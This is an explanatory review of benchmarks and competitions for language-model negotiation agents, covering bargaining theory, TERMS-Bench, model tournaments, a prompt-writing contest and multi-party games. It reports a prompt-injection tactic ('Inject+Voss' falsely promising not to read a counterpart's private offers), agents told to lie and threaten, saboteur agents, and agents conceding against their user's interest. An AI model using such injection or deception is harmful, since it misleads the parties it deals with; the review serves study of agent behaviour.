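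A sealed-bid procedure reaches this maximum. Each side names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In an equilibrium that the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson described, a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost c asks 2c/3 + 1/4. If the value is 0.8 and the cost is 0.2, the bid is about 0.62 and the ask about 0.38, so they trade at 0.5. If the value is 0.6 and the cost is 0.5, the bid is about 0.48 and the ask about 0.58, so they don't trade and forgo a combined gain of 0.1. A higher bid would allow some of these small-gain trades, but the buyer would pay more in all the others.

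### What the theorem means for a benchmark

When both limits are private, a benchmark should compare agents' results with the largest share of the surplus that self-interested bargainers can reach, rather than with the full surplus. That share is 84% in the uniform example. It differs for other ranges and probabilities, so a designer has to calculate it for each benchmark.

Language-model agents can still exceed this limit, because they don't always pursue their own gain. Two agents that truthfully told each other the worst price they would accept could make every worthwhile sale. A result above the limit means that at least one agent gave up an advantage that a self-interested bargainer would have kept. This benefits the pair, but that agent's user may get a worse price.

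An early experiment may show this happening. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain over a price without knowing each other's limits. They traded in around 92% of cases, which the researchers contrasted with a theoretical upper bound of around 74% from related models. The comparison is loose because the 92% is the share of cases that ended in a sale, while the 74% is a cap on the share of the gains under an unfavourable distribution. The agents also had no information about how likely the other side's possible limits were, so theory gives no exact prediction for them.

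The prompts described the agents as "strategic, aggressive, patient, and completely rational", but they agreed on prices close to the midpoint between the two limits, with an average deviation of 8.7% of the surplus. In earlier trials, agents had sometimes treated their minimum price as a target, so Deng and colleagues added repeated instructions that this minimum was absolute. They regard the results as a proof of concept rather than an evaluation of any model.

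### TERMS-Bench: a counterpart with known rules

When two language models fail to agree, it's hard to tell which one caused the failure. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) avoids this problem by replacing one of the models with a program. The team is mainly from Stanford and is separate from the one behind *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. The paper's benchmark, TERMS-Bench, tests a language model as the buyer or seller in price negotiations of up to ten rounds.

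The simulated counterpart has a hidden type with three parts: its limit price, its urgency on a scale from 0 to 1, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. A formula uses this type to decide whether to accept an offer, walk away or make a counteroffer. GPT-5.2 only puts the decision into words. After the counterpart's opening price, its counteroffers follow this rule:

new price = last price − λ × (last price − limit price) + a random change

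Suppose a simulated seller with a limit of $60 has asked for $100. If λ is 0.25 and the random change is zero, it next asks for $90, then $82.50. Urgency and a conciliatory stance raise λ, while an aggressive stance lowers it. A large concession by the agent can also lower λ, so an agent that concedes quickly may get less in return. The counterpart never goes past its limit or takes back a concession.

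The negotiations come in three regimes. In the overlap regime, a deal is possible and the agent has to get a good price. The urgency-shift regime is the same except that the counterpart is more pressed for time. In the no-deal regime, the limits don't overlap and the agent should leave. Each regime uses six families of counterpart:

| Family | What mainly drives its prices | What its messages convey |
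|---|---|---|
| Candid | its hidden type | informative cues about its stance |
| Taciturn | its hidden type | little |
| Expressive | the agent's recent behaviour | informative cues about its stance |
| Strategic | the agent's recent behaviour | little |
| Stochastic | a noisy version of the rules | weak cues |
| Adversarial | hard bargaining, usually with an aggressive stance | pressure |

Each agent plays 100 negotiations for every combination of regime and family, or 1,800 in total. The starting conditions and random numbers are the same for every agent.

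### Similar agreement rates, different prices

Zhang and colleagues separately score the surplus an agent gets, whether it agrees when it should, how well it infers the counterpart's type, and whether it follows the rules. Their "surplus efficiency" is the agent's own gain divided by the joint surplus, averaged over negotiations where a deal was possible. It equals the agreement rate multiplied by the agent's average share per deal. Despite its name, it mostly measures how much value the agent claims, because the agents bargain only over price.

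The table shows eight of the 13 models and the best of three simple rules, which moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. Serious violations include going past one's own limit, naming a price outside the allowed range, and taking an invalid action.

| Agent | Agreement rate when a deal is possible | Own share per deal | Own share, failures as zero | Error about counterpart's type | Negotiations with serious violations |
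|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 | 0.222 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 | 0.218 | 1.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.672 | 0.660 | 0.229 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 | 0.228 | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 0.601 | 0.212 | 1.50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.531 | 0.242 | 0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.247 | 0.06% |
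| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 | 0.251 | 0% |
| Fixed 30% rule | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 | – | 0% |

Twelve of the 13 models agreed in 95.1% to 99.9% of the negotiations where a deal was possible, so the agreement rate barely distinguishes them. The share each won for itself varies more, from 0.522 to 0.694. GPT-4o-mini, an older, smaller model included for comparison, did worse than all three simple rules. In the no-deal regime, only Qwen3.6-Plus ever agreed, in 0.17% of cases.

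These agreement rates are consistent with the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. The simulated counterpart moves towards its limit by formula instead of choosing its best reply to the agent. It also walks away only after several rounds, and only if the offer is beyond its limit, so a patient agent can close almost every worthwhile sale.

The separate scores also show that every model got a smaller share from counterparts whose messages gave useful cues about their stance than from those whose messages gave little away. The gap ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to agents conceding too much after friendly messages and reacting badly to pressure. The frontier models' estimates of the counterpart's type did not improve over ten rounds.

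The program knows the counterpart's type, so the researchers could test whether giving the agent this information helped. They calculated a reference policy, the best strategy against this particular simulator, and measured how much of the gap between the agent's performance and that policy's each kind of help closed. Giving the agent exact probabilities for the counterpart's type closed 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% for Grok 4.20. Revealing the actual type closed another 82% for Grok 4.20 and took Claude Opus 4.7 past the reference policy.

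These two models could use a definite fact but gained little from probabilities. GPT-4o-mini hardly benefited from either, and about 98% of its gap remained after the researchers revealed the type. In this it resembled the car buyers and sellers who knew each other's priorities but still traded badly.

In 192 simulated negotiations to buy items for resale, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, while the best simple rule earned $48,776. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of the negotiations and lost money on about a third of the purchases it made.

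### What a fixed counterpart leaves out

A fixed counterpart makes results easy to reproduce and compare, because anyone with the same seed can recreate the same conditions. One that runs on a commercial model changes whenever the company updates it. The ranking of the 11 models also changed little when Zhang and colleagues replaced the artificial price ranges with data on 831 Amazon products (rank correlation 0.90).

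The benchmark tests only half of a negotiation, because the formulas for the counterpart's prices and acceptances use the agent's offers but not its arguments. An agent therefore gains nothing by explaining its constraints or proposing a fair split. The counterpart also can't learn to distrust an agent that bluffs. Two agents that each do well here by holding firm might deadlock with each other, and the benchmark wouldn't detect this.

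The scores also depend on the designers' assumptions about how people bargain. According to the TERMS-Bench project site, the counterpart's rules penalise fast concessions and reward rigidity, so a firm agent has an advantage by design. Other partners may behave differently, and a developer could train an agent to exploit these formulas. The benchmark is most useful for finding out why an agent gets poor prices. Researchers still have to pair two agents with each other to learn how often they reach a deal.

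### Separating offers from talk

Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament in 2026 that paired models with each other. In ordinary conversation, it can be unclear whether "I might manage $900" is an offer. Their agents therefore use separate commands to make a binding offer, accept or reject one, send a message, look up past prices, or quit. Only an accepted offer counts as a deal, so a program can score the result without interpreting the conversation.

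Each pairing negotiated over 600 items, of which 400 allowed a worthwhile sale and 200 did not. Bergemann and colleagues report three main measures:

- Violation rate: how often an agent accepts a price beyond its own limit.
- Surplus share: how much of the joint surplus each side gets when both gain from the deal.
- Deal rate: how often a pair trades when a worthwhile sale is possible.

The table gives each model's average against all five models, including itself. The last column covers the 200 items that the parties should not have traded.

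| Model | Surplus share as buyer / seller | Deal rate as buyer / seller | Sold at a loss when no worthwhile sale existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% / 77.0% | 98.0% / 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% / 72.6% | 96.7% / 91.7% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% / 57.7% | 94.0% / 95.2% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% / 49.6% | 94.4% / 92.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% / 57.6% | 86.4% / 94.9% | 1.9% |

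The o3 model opened aggressively and still closed the most deals. As a seller, it first asked for about three times its limit price, while the others asked for about twice theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash was accommodating as a buyer, and its negotiations in that role were also the shortest. Sellers had an advantage in most pairings, possibly because they posted the first price.

A model's results also depended heavily on its partner. o3 took 88.4% of the surplus when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7% when selling to a copy of itself. o3 and its copy reached a deal 99.3% of the time, compared with 83.0% when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testing every model against the same counterpart would not reveal these differences.

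### How many deals should the agents have made?

The average deal rate over all 25 pairings was 93.9%. Given the theorem, the remaining 6.1% may not be a failure. For a Craigslist item listed at $200, for example, Bergemann and colleagues assume a lowest past price of $100. They then draw the seller's limit uniformly at random from $60 to $90 and the buyer's from $40 to $210.

The method from the uniform example gives the best result that self-interested parties who knew these ranges could achieve. They would skip sales worth less than about $14, making only 89% of the worthwhile sales but still getting about 99% of the surplus.

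The 89% and the 93.9% aren't directly comparable, because the tournament also includes Amazon products with other price ranges, and its agents see past prices but not the rule for drawing limits. Still, an agent with a deal rate of 90% could be bargaining as well as a self-interested agent can. A missed gain of $5 also lowers the deal rate as much as one of $500. Weighting each missed sale by its surplus would show how much value the pair lost.

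Some deals reduce the joint surplus. Suppose a seller with a limit of $100 sells for $80 to a buyer with a limit of $90. The buyer gains $10 but the seller loses $20, a joint loss of $10. When o3 was the buyer and no price could benefit both sides, it got the seller to accept a loss like this in 5.0% of negotiations on average. The rate was 11.5% against GPT-4.1 and 9.5% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but zero against another o3. These deals would raise o3's average gain, so a user who looked only at that number wouldn't see the joint loss.

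### Training changes both sides' results

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then practised against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for valid commands, consistent offers and their own share of the surplus.

We can measure how this affected each side by multiplying the deal rate by each party's share, as the researchers do to score the frontier models. The table shows the average gains of the trained model, its partner GPT-4.1, and the pair, where 100 is the full joint surplus.

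| Model and role | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B buyer | 22.7 / 74.6 / 97.3 | 32.1 / 39.6 / 71.8 | 21.0 / 74.5 / 95.5 |
| 14B seller | 38.3 / 58.9 / 97.3 | 28.6 / 20.7 / 49.3 | 39.8 / 59.2 / 99.0 |
| 8B buyer | 15.7 / 54.3 / 70.0 | 35.2 / 51.1 / 86.3 | 14.2 / 55.5 / 69.8 |
| 8B seller | 26.0 / 54.0 / 80.0 | 42.5 / 27.7 / 70.3 | 24.8 / 53.5 / 78.3 |

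Imitation made the models hold out for better prices. This raised the model's own gain in three of the four cases, but it also reduced the pair's total in three. The 14B seller became so demanding that more than half of the worthwhile sales failed, leaving both sides worse off. Only the 8B buyer didn't reduce the pair's total, because it had been so weak at first that it learned to close more deals as well as better ones.

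Reinforcement learning almost exactly reversed these changes. When the 14B model was the buyer, the pair's total rose by about 24 points, but the trained model's own gain fell by 11 while its partner's rose by 35. Both sides gained only when the 14B model was the seller. The 8B buyer lost 21 points and its partner gained about 4, so the pair was worse off overall. Results followed the same pattern against o3-mini, which was not a training opponent.

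When no worthwhile sale was possible, the 8B seller agreed to a loss in up to 0.5% of negotiations after imitation, but after reinforcement learning it did so in 4.0% against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against o3-mini. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward. A deal could earn the model a positive share of the surplus, while walking away always earned zero for that part of the reward, so the model learned to close deals. A loss-making deal also earned zero, so that part of the reward did not discourage it.

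This explains why the models made more deals, but not why three of the four earned less on average even though their own share was part of the reward. More than half of the maximum reward came from valid commands and consistent offers, which may have outweighed the incentive to bargain well. The researchers call this a pilot study, with two model sizes and one training opponent. They suggest adding an explicit penalty for loss-making deals and using a wider range of opponents.

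### Comparing agents with a Bayesian equilibrium

A designer can also calculate how rational parties would play the exact game and compare the agents' play with that. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (current version July 2026) does this for supply contracts. Its reference is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes the best offers and replies it can, given its beliefs about the other, and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule after each move.

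In this supply game, only the buyer, a shop, knows whether demand averages 80 units or 40. Each unit costs the supplier $30 to make and sells in the shop for $60. The best quantity is 80 units when demand is high, with an expected joint surplus of about $2,160, and 40 units when demand is low, with an expected joint surplus of about $960.

Unlike in the Myerson–Satterthwaite setting, only the buyer has private information and a profitable contract always exists, so full agreement is a reasonable target. The equilibrium loses value mainly through delay. If the supplier moves first, a high-demand shop accepts at once, while a low-demand shop rejects the offer and proposes its own contract in round two. The delay shows that its demand is low. If the shop moves first, its opening offer reveals its demand, and the two sides agree immediately.

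The study's main results cover 2,160 negotiations in which nine models each bargained with a copy of themselves:

| Negotiators | Agreement rate | Average rounds | Share of best surplus | Share after discounting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All language models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Flagship models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
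| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Bayesian equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

The models fall short of the equilibrium by 4.6 percentage points before discounting and 30.2 points after. The equilibrium also loses 3.6% to delay, so some of the models' loss is unavoidable.

Sellers that moved first often wasted a round by offering a compromise. Their opening offers averaged 60.5 units, about halfway between the best quantities for high-demand and low-demand shops. A contract for 60 units would create only about 83% of the maximum surplus with a high-demand shop and 62% with a low-demand one. In equilibrium, the seller makes a first offer that only a high-demand shop will accept.

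How much the extra rounds matter depends on how much delay actually reduces a firm's profit. The prompts gave each side a discount factor, ranging from 0.4 to 0.9. A factor of 0.9 means that a profit in the next round is worth 90% of the same profit now. In practice, though, two models can exchange offers within seconds, so a firm may lose almost nothing by waiting. The study treats the discounted result as a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses.

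Discounting can also reverse the ranking. Qwen3-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash both reached 98.7% of the best surplus before discounting. Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds and kept only 50.8% after discounting, while Gemini 2.5 Flash took 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3%.

The models also split the surplus more evenly than the equilibrium does. Model buyers got 40.2% of the surplus when the seller was much more patient, compared with about 13% in equilibrium, and 70.9% when the buyer was much more patient, compared with about 91% in equilibrium. The equilibrium strategy is the best reply only to a partner that also plays it, so neither agent is necessarily making a mistake.

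## An open competition between negotiating agents, and what its prize rule rewards

Bergemann and colleagues compared five models in the same price negotiations. In a competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran in February 2025, every agent instead used the same model, and people competed by writing the agents' instructions. The results appeared in the journal PNAS in 2026. The organisers ranked the entrants and gave prizes to the best, so an entrant might have gained by harming rivals rather than by finding good agreements.

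Vaccaro and colleagues modelled the competition on two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Axelrod invited experts to submit strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player nothing. The strategies competed in a round robin, with each playing every other. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won by cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's last move. Axelrod found that high-scoring entries differed from low-scoring ones in being "nice", meaning that they never defected first.

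### One model and 197 prompts

The competition drew 278 people from more than 40 countries, ranging from students to experienced negotiators. They practised on the sale of a used lamp, and 254 of them submitted a prompt for a preliminary round, in which agents negotiated the price of a table. After seeing their results, they could revise their prompts and practise on a negotiation between a landlord and a tenant. The 197 agents in the final round negotiated an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a used chair.

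In each exercise, each of the 197 finalists negotiated with every other finalist twice, once in each role, which made 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations per exercise. Including the preliminary round, the competition had 180,098 negotiations in total.

The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues began each agent's instructions by telling it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the entrant's advice. The competition therefore compared entrants' instructions on one old model, and its results provide little evidence of how well a model negotiates by itself.

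The organisers scored four things:

- Value claiming: the agent's own gain over its walk-away value in the price negotiations, or its own points in the contracts.
- Value creation: the two sides' points added together, for the contracts only.
- Subjective value: how the counterpart rated the outcome, the fairness, the process and the relationship in a standard questionnaire.
- Efficiency: the number of messages, where fewer is better. As in AgenticPay, the word refers to speed.

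### Nearly every deal was worth the same

The value-creation score mostly reflects how often agents agreed, although it should show whether they traded across issues. Without a deal, each side received 500 points, or 1,000 together. Employment deals averaged about 4,290 joint points, with a standard deviation of only 87, and rental deals averaged about 5,470, with a standard deviation of 264.

If every deal in an exercise were worth exactly the average, an agent's value-creation score would depend only on its deal rate. This simple assumption reproduces the published figures almost exactly:

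| Joint points | Employment | Rental |
|---|---|---|
| Average deal rate (lowest / highest agent) | 69% (44% / 84%) | 63% (39% / 87%) |
| Average, predicted from the deal rate | 3,270 | 3,816 |
| Average, actual | 3,267 | 3,807 |
| Lowest / highest agent, predicted | 2,448 / 3,764 | 2,743 / 4,889 |
| Lowest / highest agent, actual | 2,457 / 3,772 | 2,708 / 4,891 |

Vaccaro and colleagues see the wide spread between agents as a sign of how much skill at trading across issues matters. Going by the table, a simpler explanation is that some agents failed to agree more than half the time. Either most pairs found packages of similar total value, or the exercises left little to gain from a better package. The published points don't show how close the deals came to the Pareto frontier, because measuring that requires the highest possible joint total.

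### What went with warmth and dominance

Vaccaro and colleagues measured each entry's style by having GPT-4.5 rate from 0 to 100 how much its prompt emphasised warmth (being friendly and showing empathy for the other side's needs) and how much it emphasised dominance (being firm and advocating for one's own needs). As a check, one of the researchers rated a random fifth of the prompts, and these ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect).

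They then fitted a regression for each outcome, with the two ratings as the only explanatory variables. The table shows the coefficients multiplied by 50, so that each figure compares two agents 50 points apart on one scale and equal on the other. Brackets mark differences that are not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
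|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair, own gain | +$3 | (−$1) | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment, own points | +112 | −33 | (+26) | +28 |
| Rental, own points | +226 | −90 | (−17) | (+10) |
| Employment, joint points | +338 | (+3) | (−26) | −7 |
| Rental, joint points | +522 | (−7) | (−96) | −17 |

Warm agents did better because they reached more deals. In the employment exercise, a 50-point increase in warmth was associated with a rise in the deal rate from 69% to about 79%. In the deals they reached, warm agents got slightly worse terms than cold ones and created no more value. They also asked more questions, but the answers evidently didn't help them find better packages.

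Counterparts' satisfaction follows the same pattern. Their average ratings were between 4.4 and 5.0 in the final round, and a 50-point increase in warmth raised them by about a quarter of a point for the chair and roughly half a point for the contracts. Agents gave lower ratings when they failed to agree, but among negotiations that ended in a deal, the same increase in warmth made a difference of less than 0.02 points.

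These associations can't show that adding warmth to a prompt would improve it. Entrants chose their own style, and cold prompts may have been worse in other ways. For example, an entry called Loser, which scored zero on both scales, simply told the agent to be the worst negotiator possible. The ratings also overlap with skill and with the outcomes. The definition of dominance given to GPT-4.5 included advice on using one's walk-away value, and the definition of warmth included raising the counterpart's satisfaction. In the final round, the two ratings together explained at most about 1% of the variation between individual negotiations.

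A study by Vaccaro, in which researchers set the style by prompting chatbots to be warm, dominant or both, gave a different result. According to preliminary results in the 2025 summit programme of the Program on Negotiation, a university consortium, warmth made the people negotiating with the chatbot more satisfied but worsened the chatbot's own outcomes, and dominance did the opposite. Combining the two improved both satisfaction and the chatbot's outcomes.

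The benefit of warmth may also shrink as agents get better at closing deals. An agent earned about 2,230 points more from a rental deal than from no deal, but agents 50 points warmer earned about 90 fewer points per deal. If warmth caused these differences, an agent that already closed more than about 96% of its negotiations could not make up the loss even by closing all of them. In TERMS-Bench, most current models were near or above that rate when a deal was possible.

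### Ruthless, warm and well prepared

In the chair exercise, the seller could sell to a shop for $40 and the buyer could get a similar chair for $120, so there was $80 to share. The agent "The Art of the Deal", which scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth, had instructions to lie, make threats and never settle. As the seller in a published transcript, it turned down $125 and then $120, though even $120 would have given it the entire $80. It held out for $140, and the negotiation ended without a deal.

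"Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its creator made building rapport its main goal, but also told it to use everything it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. In its transcript, it expressed sympathy for the buyer's tight budget, then sold the chair with a small cushion for $126. The buyer called this a great compromise even though it could have paid $120 at the shop, so a counterpart's satisfaction doesn't prove that a deal is acceptable.

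Therapist 2.0 also shows that the result only loosely matches Axelrod's. A nice strategy in Axelrod's sense never defects first, but a warm prompt may change only how an agent talks, while the agent still takes as much as it can.

The winner, NegoMate, had instructions to write a long analysis before negotiating, covering its goals, the importance of each issue, its limits and the other side's likely priorities, and then a plan for concessions. This is chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model write intermediate reasoning before it answers. Its instructions were also to keep these notes from its counterpart. NegoMate came first for points earned in the contracts, second for counterparts' satisfaction and third for value created. Many current models reason before answering without such a prompt, so the same instructions might give less of an advantage now.

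Another tactic, prompt injection, works only against AI. It means sending text that the other model wrongly treats as an instruction. The agent "Inject+Voss" asked its counterpart to list three offers, ending with the best and final one, and falsely promised that it would not see the answer. One buyer listed $100, $110 and $120, and Inject+Voss, the seller, accepted $120. The deal was efficient, but the seller took the whole surplus. Inject+Voss ranked second for value claimed and in the bottom 12% for satisfaction.

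Vaccaro and colleagues observed a few successful entries but did not test these tactics systematically, so nobody knows how much of NegoMate's lead came from its reasoning, its concealment or its negotiating advice.

### The press release and the regressions

MIT Sloan (2026) reports in its press release that warm agents "consistently outperformed" cold and ruthless ones. The regressions support this for averages that include failed negotiations, but not for the terms of the deals that agents reached. The release also credits Therapist 2.0's success to its combination of warmth and dominance. Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether the two traits did more together than separately and found no significant effect on any main outcome, so the evidence for a special combination comes from individual entries.

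The final-round regressions found no significant link between dominance and the deal rate in any of the three exercises. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, writes that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse, which was true of some agents. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations more often failed. A lack of warmth predicted failure more directly than dominance did. Walsh also quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, as cautioning that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and can't risk leaving.

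### How a prize for rank can reward spite

Caspar Oesterheld explains in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* that if a competition awards prizes by rank, an entrant can gain by lowering a rival's score, even if it loses points itself. An entrant trying only to maximize its own score would never give up points to hurt a rival.

Suppose every pair of agents in a round robin can reach a contract that gives each side 50 points. One entrant instead insists on a clause that reduces its own result to 48 and its counterpart's to 20. It does this in every negotiation, and everyone else cooperates. The entrant averages 48, but its effect on each rival depends on the size of the field, because a rival meets it only once:

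| Entrants | Spiteful agent's average | Every other agent's average | Spiteful agent's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 40 | first |
| 16 | 48 | 48 | tied |
| 197 | 48 | 49.85 | last |

With four entrants, the agent wins alone instead of sharing first place, although each of its deals creates 68 points instead of 100. In general, if spite costs the agent c points per negotiation and costs its counterpart h, then in a field of n entrants it improves the agent's standing against every rival when:

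h ÷ (n − 1) > c

Axelrod's game gives little scope for this. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players get 30 points each. A player that always defects against tit for tat gets 14 and its opponent gets 9, so c is 16 and h is 21. Always defecting beats tit for tat when they are the only two entrants, but loses if a third entrant also plays tit for tat. Oesterheld likewise guesses that spite matters little in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where players must give up many points to hurt an opponent, and expects more opportunities for it in complex games.

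The problem remains in a large field if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other. Each could cooperate with everyone else and sabotage only its rival. Both entrants' losses are then spread over all their negotiations, so sabotage gives an entrant an advantage whenever it hurts the rival more than itself.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct solution is to pay entrants in proportion to their points, so that a rival's score doesn't affect anyone's reward. Oesterheld considers this impractical. It would pay people merely for entering, and charging a fee to prevent that might bring the contest under gambling rules. Entrants also often compete mainly for prestige, which organisers can't control.

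The Cooperative AI Foundation post instead recommends dividing the entrants at random into two groups. Agents negotiate only with members of the other group, and the organisers rank them only within their own. In the four-entrant example, the spiteful agent would average 48 and rank below the other member of its group, which would average 50, because the agents it harmed are ranked separately.

Splitting the entrants into two groups would give less information about each entry. With 40 entrants in two equal groups, an agent would meet 20 opponents instead of 39, so its score would depend more on which opponents it drew. Spite is also most tempting in small contests, where losing opponents would do the most harm.

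Outsiders can also undo the remedy. Anyone with the published strategies could run a full round robin and announce a different winner, or compare the top scores of the two groups. If people care about that unofficial ranking, entrants again benefit from spite. Organisers could publish only how far each agent scored below the best in its group, but if both groups contain an identical strategy, an observer could use it to align the two scales. Publishing only the rankings within each group would hide more, but readers couldn't tell whether the runner-up was nearly as good as the winner.

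Even with the field split, rank prizes can reward risky strategies over reliable ones. If only the top places count, a strategy with a 10% chance of scoring 100 points and a 90% chance of scoring none can have a better chance of a prize than one that reliably scores 90 points and finishes between 10th and 20th.

### Did the competition reward spite?

With 197 finalists, an entrant would rarely have gained by giving up points to hurt a rival. In the rental exercise, each additional point of warmth was associated with about 4.6 more points for the agent itself and 6.5 more for its counterpart. If these were causal effects, being colder would have lowered an agent's own score and lowered its counterpart's score more, which would have improved the agent's standing only in a contest between two agents.

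The scoring rule gives some protection against clauses that harm the counterpart. Such a clause lowers the joint total and probably the counterpart's rating, and both count towards the score of the agent that wrote it. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, low satisfaction scores held Inject+Voss back in the overall ranking. The protection is incomplete because the joint total falls equally for both sides, which doesn't help the victim against the agent that caused the loss. It also disappears for any prize that rewards value claiming alone. Their July 2025 preprint gives no formula for combining the four criteria, so the strength of the protection is unknown.

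The satisfaction score could be a weakness. Oesterheld compares spite in competitions to peer review, where a reviewer may mark down a competing paper. If agents filled in the questionnaire with their entrants' prompts still in force, an entrant could have told its agent to give everyone the lowest rating. The entrant would have lost nothing by doing so, and when c is zero, spite helps in a field of any size. This could be prevented by having a separate model with no stake in the ranking fill in the questionnaire. Vaccaro and colleagues used such a model to check their ratings against people's, and found a correlation of 0.576.

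The 157 people who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant after seeing how they compared with others. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest competitive pressure as a possible reason. Many entrants expected a ruthless agent to do best, which could explain the change without spite.

Splitting the finalists into two groups would have done this competition little harm. Each finalist would still have had 196 or 198 negotiations per exercise, and the researchers found that rankings became stable after about 200. Counterparts already could not see entrants' nicknames, which made it harder to single out a rival. But the researchers have promised to release every prompt, transcript and score, so anyone could still compile a ranking of the whole field.

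## Agreements among three or more parties

Benchmark negotiations usually involve two agents at a time, as they did in the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, even though 197 agents reached its final. AgenticPay's larger markets and the treaty bargaining in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which involves up to ten agents, are exceptions. When three or more parties must settle on one agreement, some can agree at the expense of the others, so a successful negotiation may leave a party worse off than no deal would.

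### What a third party changes

Suppose A, B and C each have a walk-away value of 20 points and can choose between two contracts for a joint project:

| Contract | Points A / B / C | Joint surplus | Smallest gain | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65 / 65 / 10 | 80 | −10 | not defined |
| Second | 45 / 45 / 45 | 75 | 25 | 15,625 |

Both contracts are Pareto-efficient. If all three parties must agree, only the second can pass. If two votes are enough, A and B will choose the first, and the project will go ahead even though C loses 10 points. The first contract also has the larger joint surplus, so neither the agreement rate nor the joint surplus shows the harm to C.

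A veto would protect C, but it would also let C hold out for more than the second contract offers. Without vetoes, coalitions can be unstable. If three parties divide 90 points by majority vote, A and B may agree on 45 each. C can then offer A 50 and keep 40, and B can respond by offering C 45 and keeping 45. Whatever the division, some pair can do better by leaving the third party out, so the result may depend on who makes the last proposal.

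Pareto efficiency also tends to become a weaker test as the number of parties grows. A deal is inefficient only if some alternative would help at least one party and hurt none, and each additional party is another one the alternative could hurt.

### Six parties and a sports complex

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, tested language models on scoreable games, which are role-play exercises in which each party has a secret score for every option. Their base game adapts HarborCo, an exercise for teaching negotiation. In their version, a developer called SportCo negotiates to build a sports complex with five other parties, including a funder, an environmental group and a labour union.

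The parties must settle five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. One issue is how much SportCo pays nearby cities that expect to lose tourists, and the options include $600 million, $300 million and nothing. A deal can give a party at most 100 points. Each party has a secret minimum, or threshold, which is usually what it gets if there is no deal.

A negotiation runs as follows:

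1. SportCo proposes its ideal deal.
2. The agents speak in random order for 24 rounds. The speaker sees the last six messages, reasons in private, and then publicly supports a deal or proposes another.
3. SportCo makes a final proposal.
4. A program checks the proposal against the thresholds. It passes if it satisfies at least five parties, including SportCo and the funder, who both have a veto.

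Of the 720 deals, 55 pass, but only 12 satisfy all six parties. The other 43 give one party less than its threshold.

The original results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4's final proposal passed in 81% of negotiations but satisfied everyone in only 33%, so almost half of the negotiations ended in a deal that left one party unsatisfied. GPT-3.5's final proposal passed in 20%. When GPT-3.5 played only SportCo and GPT-4 played everyone else, the pass rate fell to 50%, which shows how much the outcome depends on the proposer. When Abdelnabi and colleagues made the game harder by raising the thresholds, leaving only 17 passing deals, GPT-4 succeeded 30% of the time.

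In other versions, one or more agents had instructions to be greedy, that is, to get as many points as possible while still aiming for a deal. A saboteur instead scored more than 100 points if the negotiation failed. Its instructions suggested isolating one party by pushing for deals that party would oppose but others might support.

The saboteur did more damage when the researchers named its victim. If the saboteur's demands suited SportCo and the funder, the three could form a coalition, and the victim scored less in the final deal. The other agents often sided with the majority against the saboteur when it had to choose its own victim.

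### One agent can do it without negotiating

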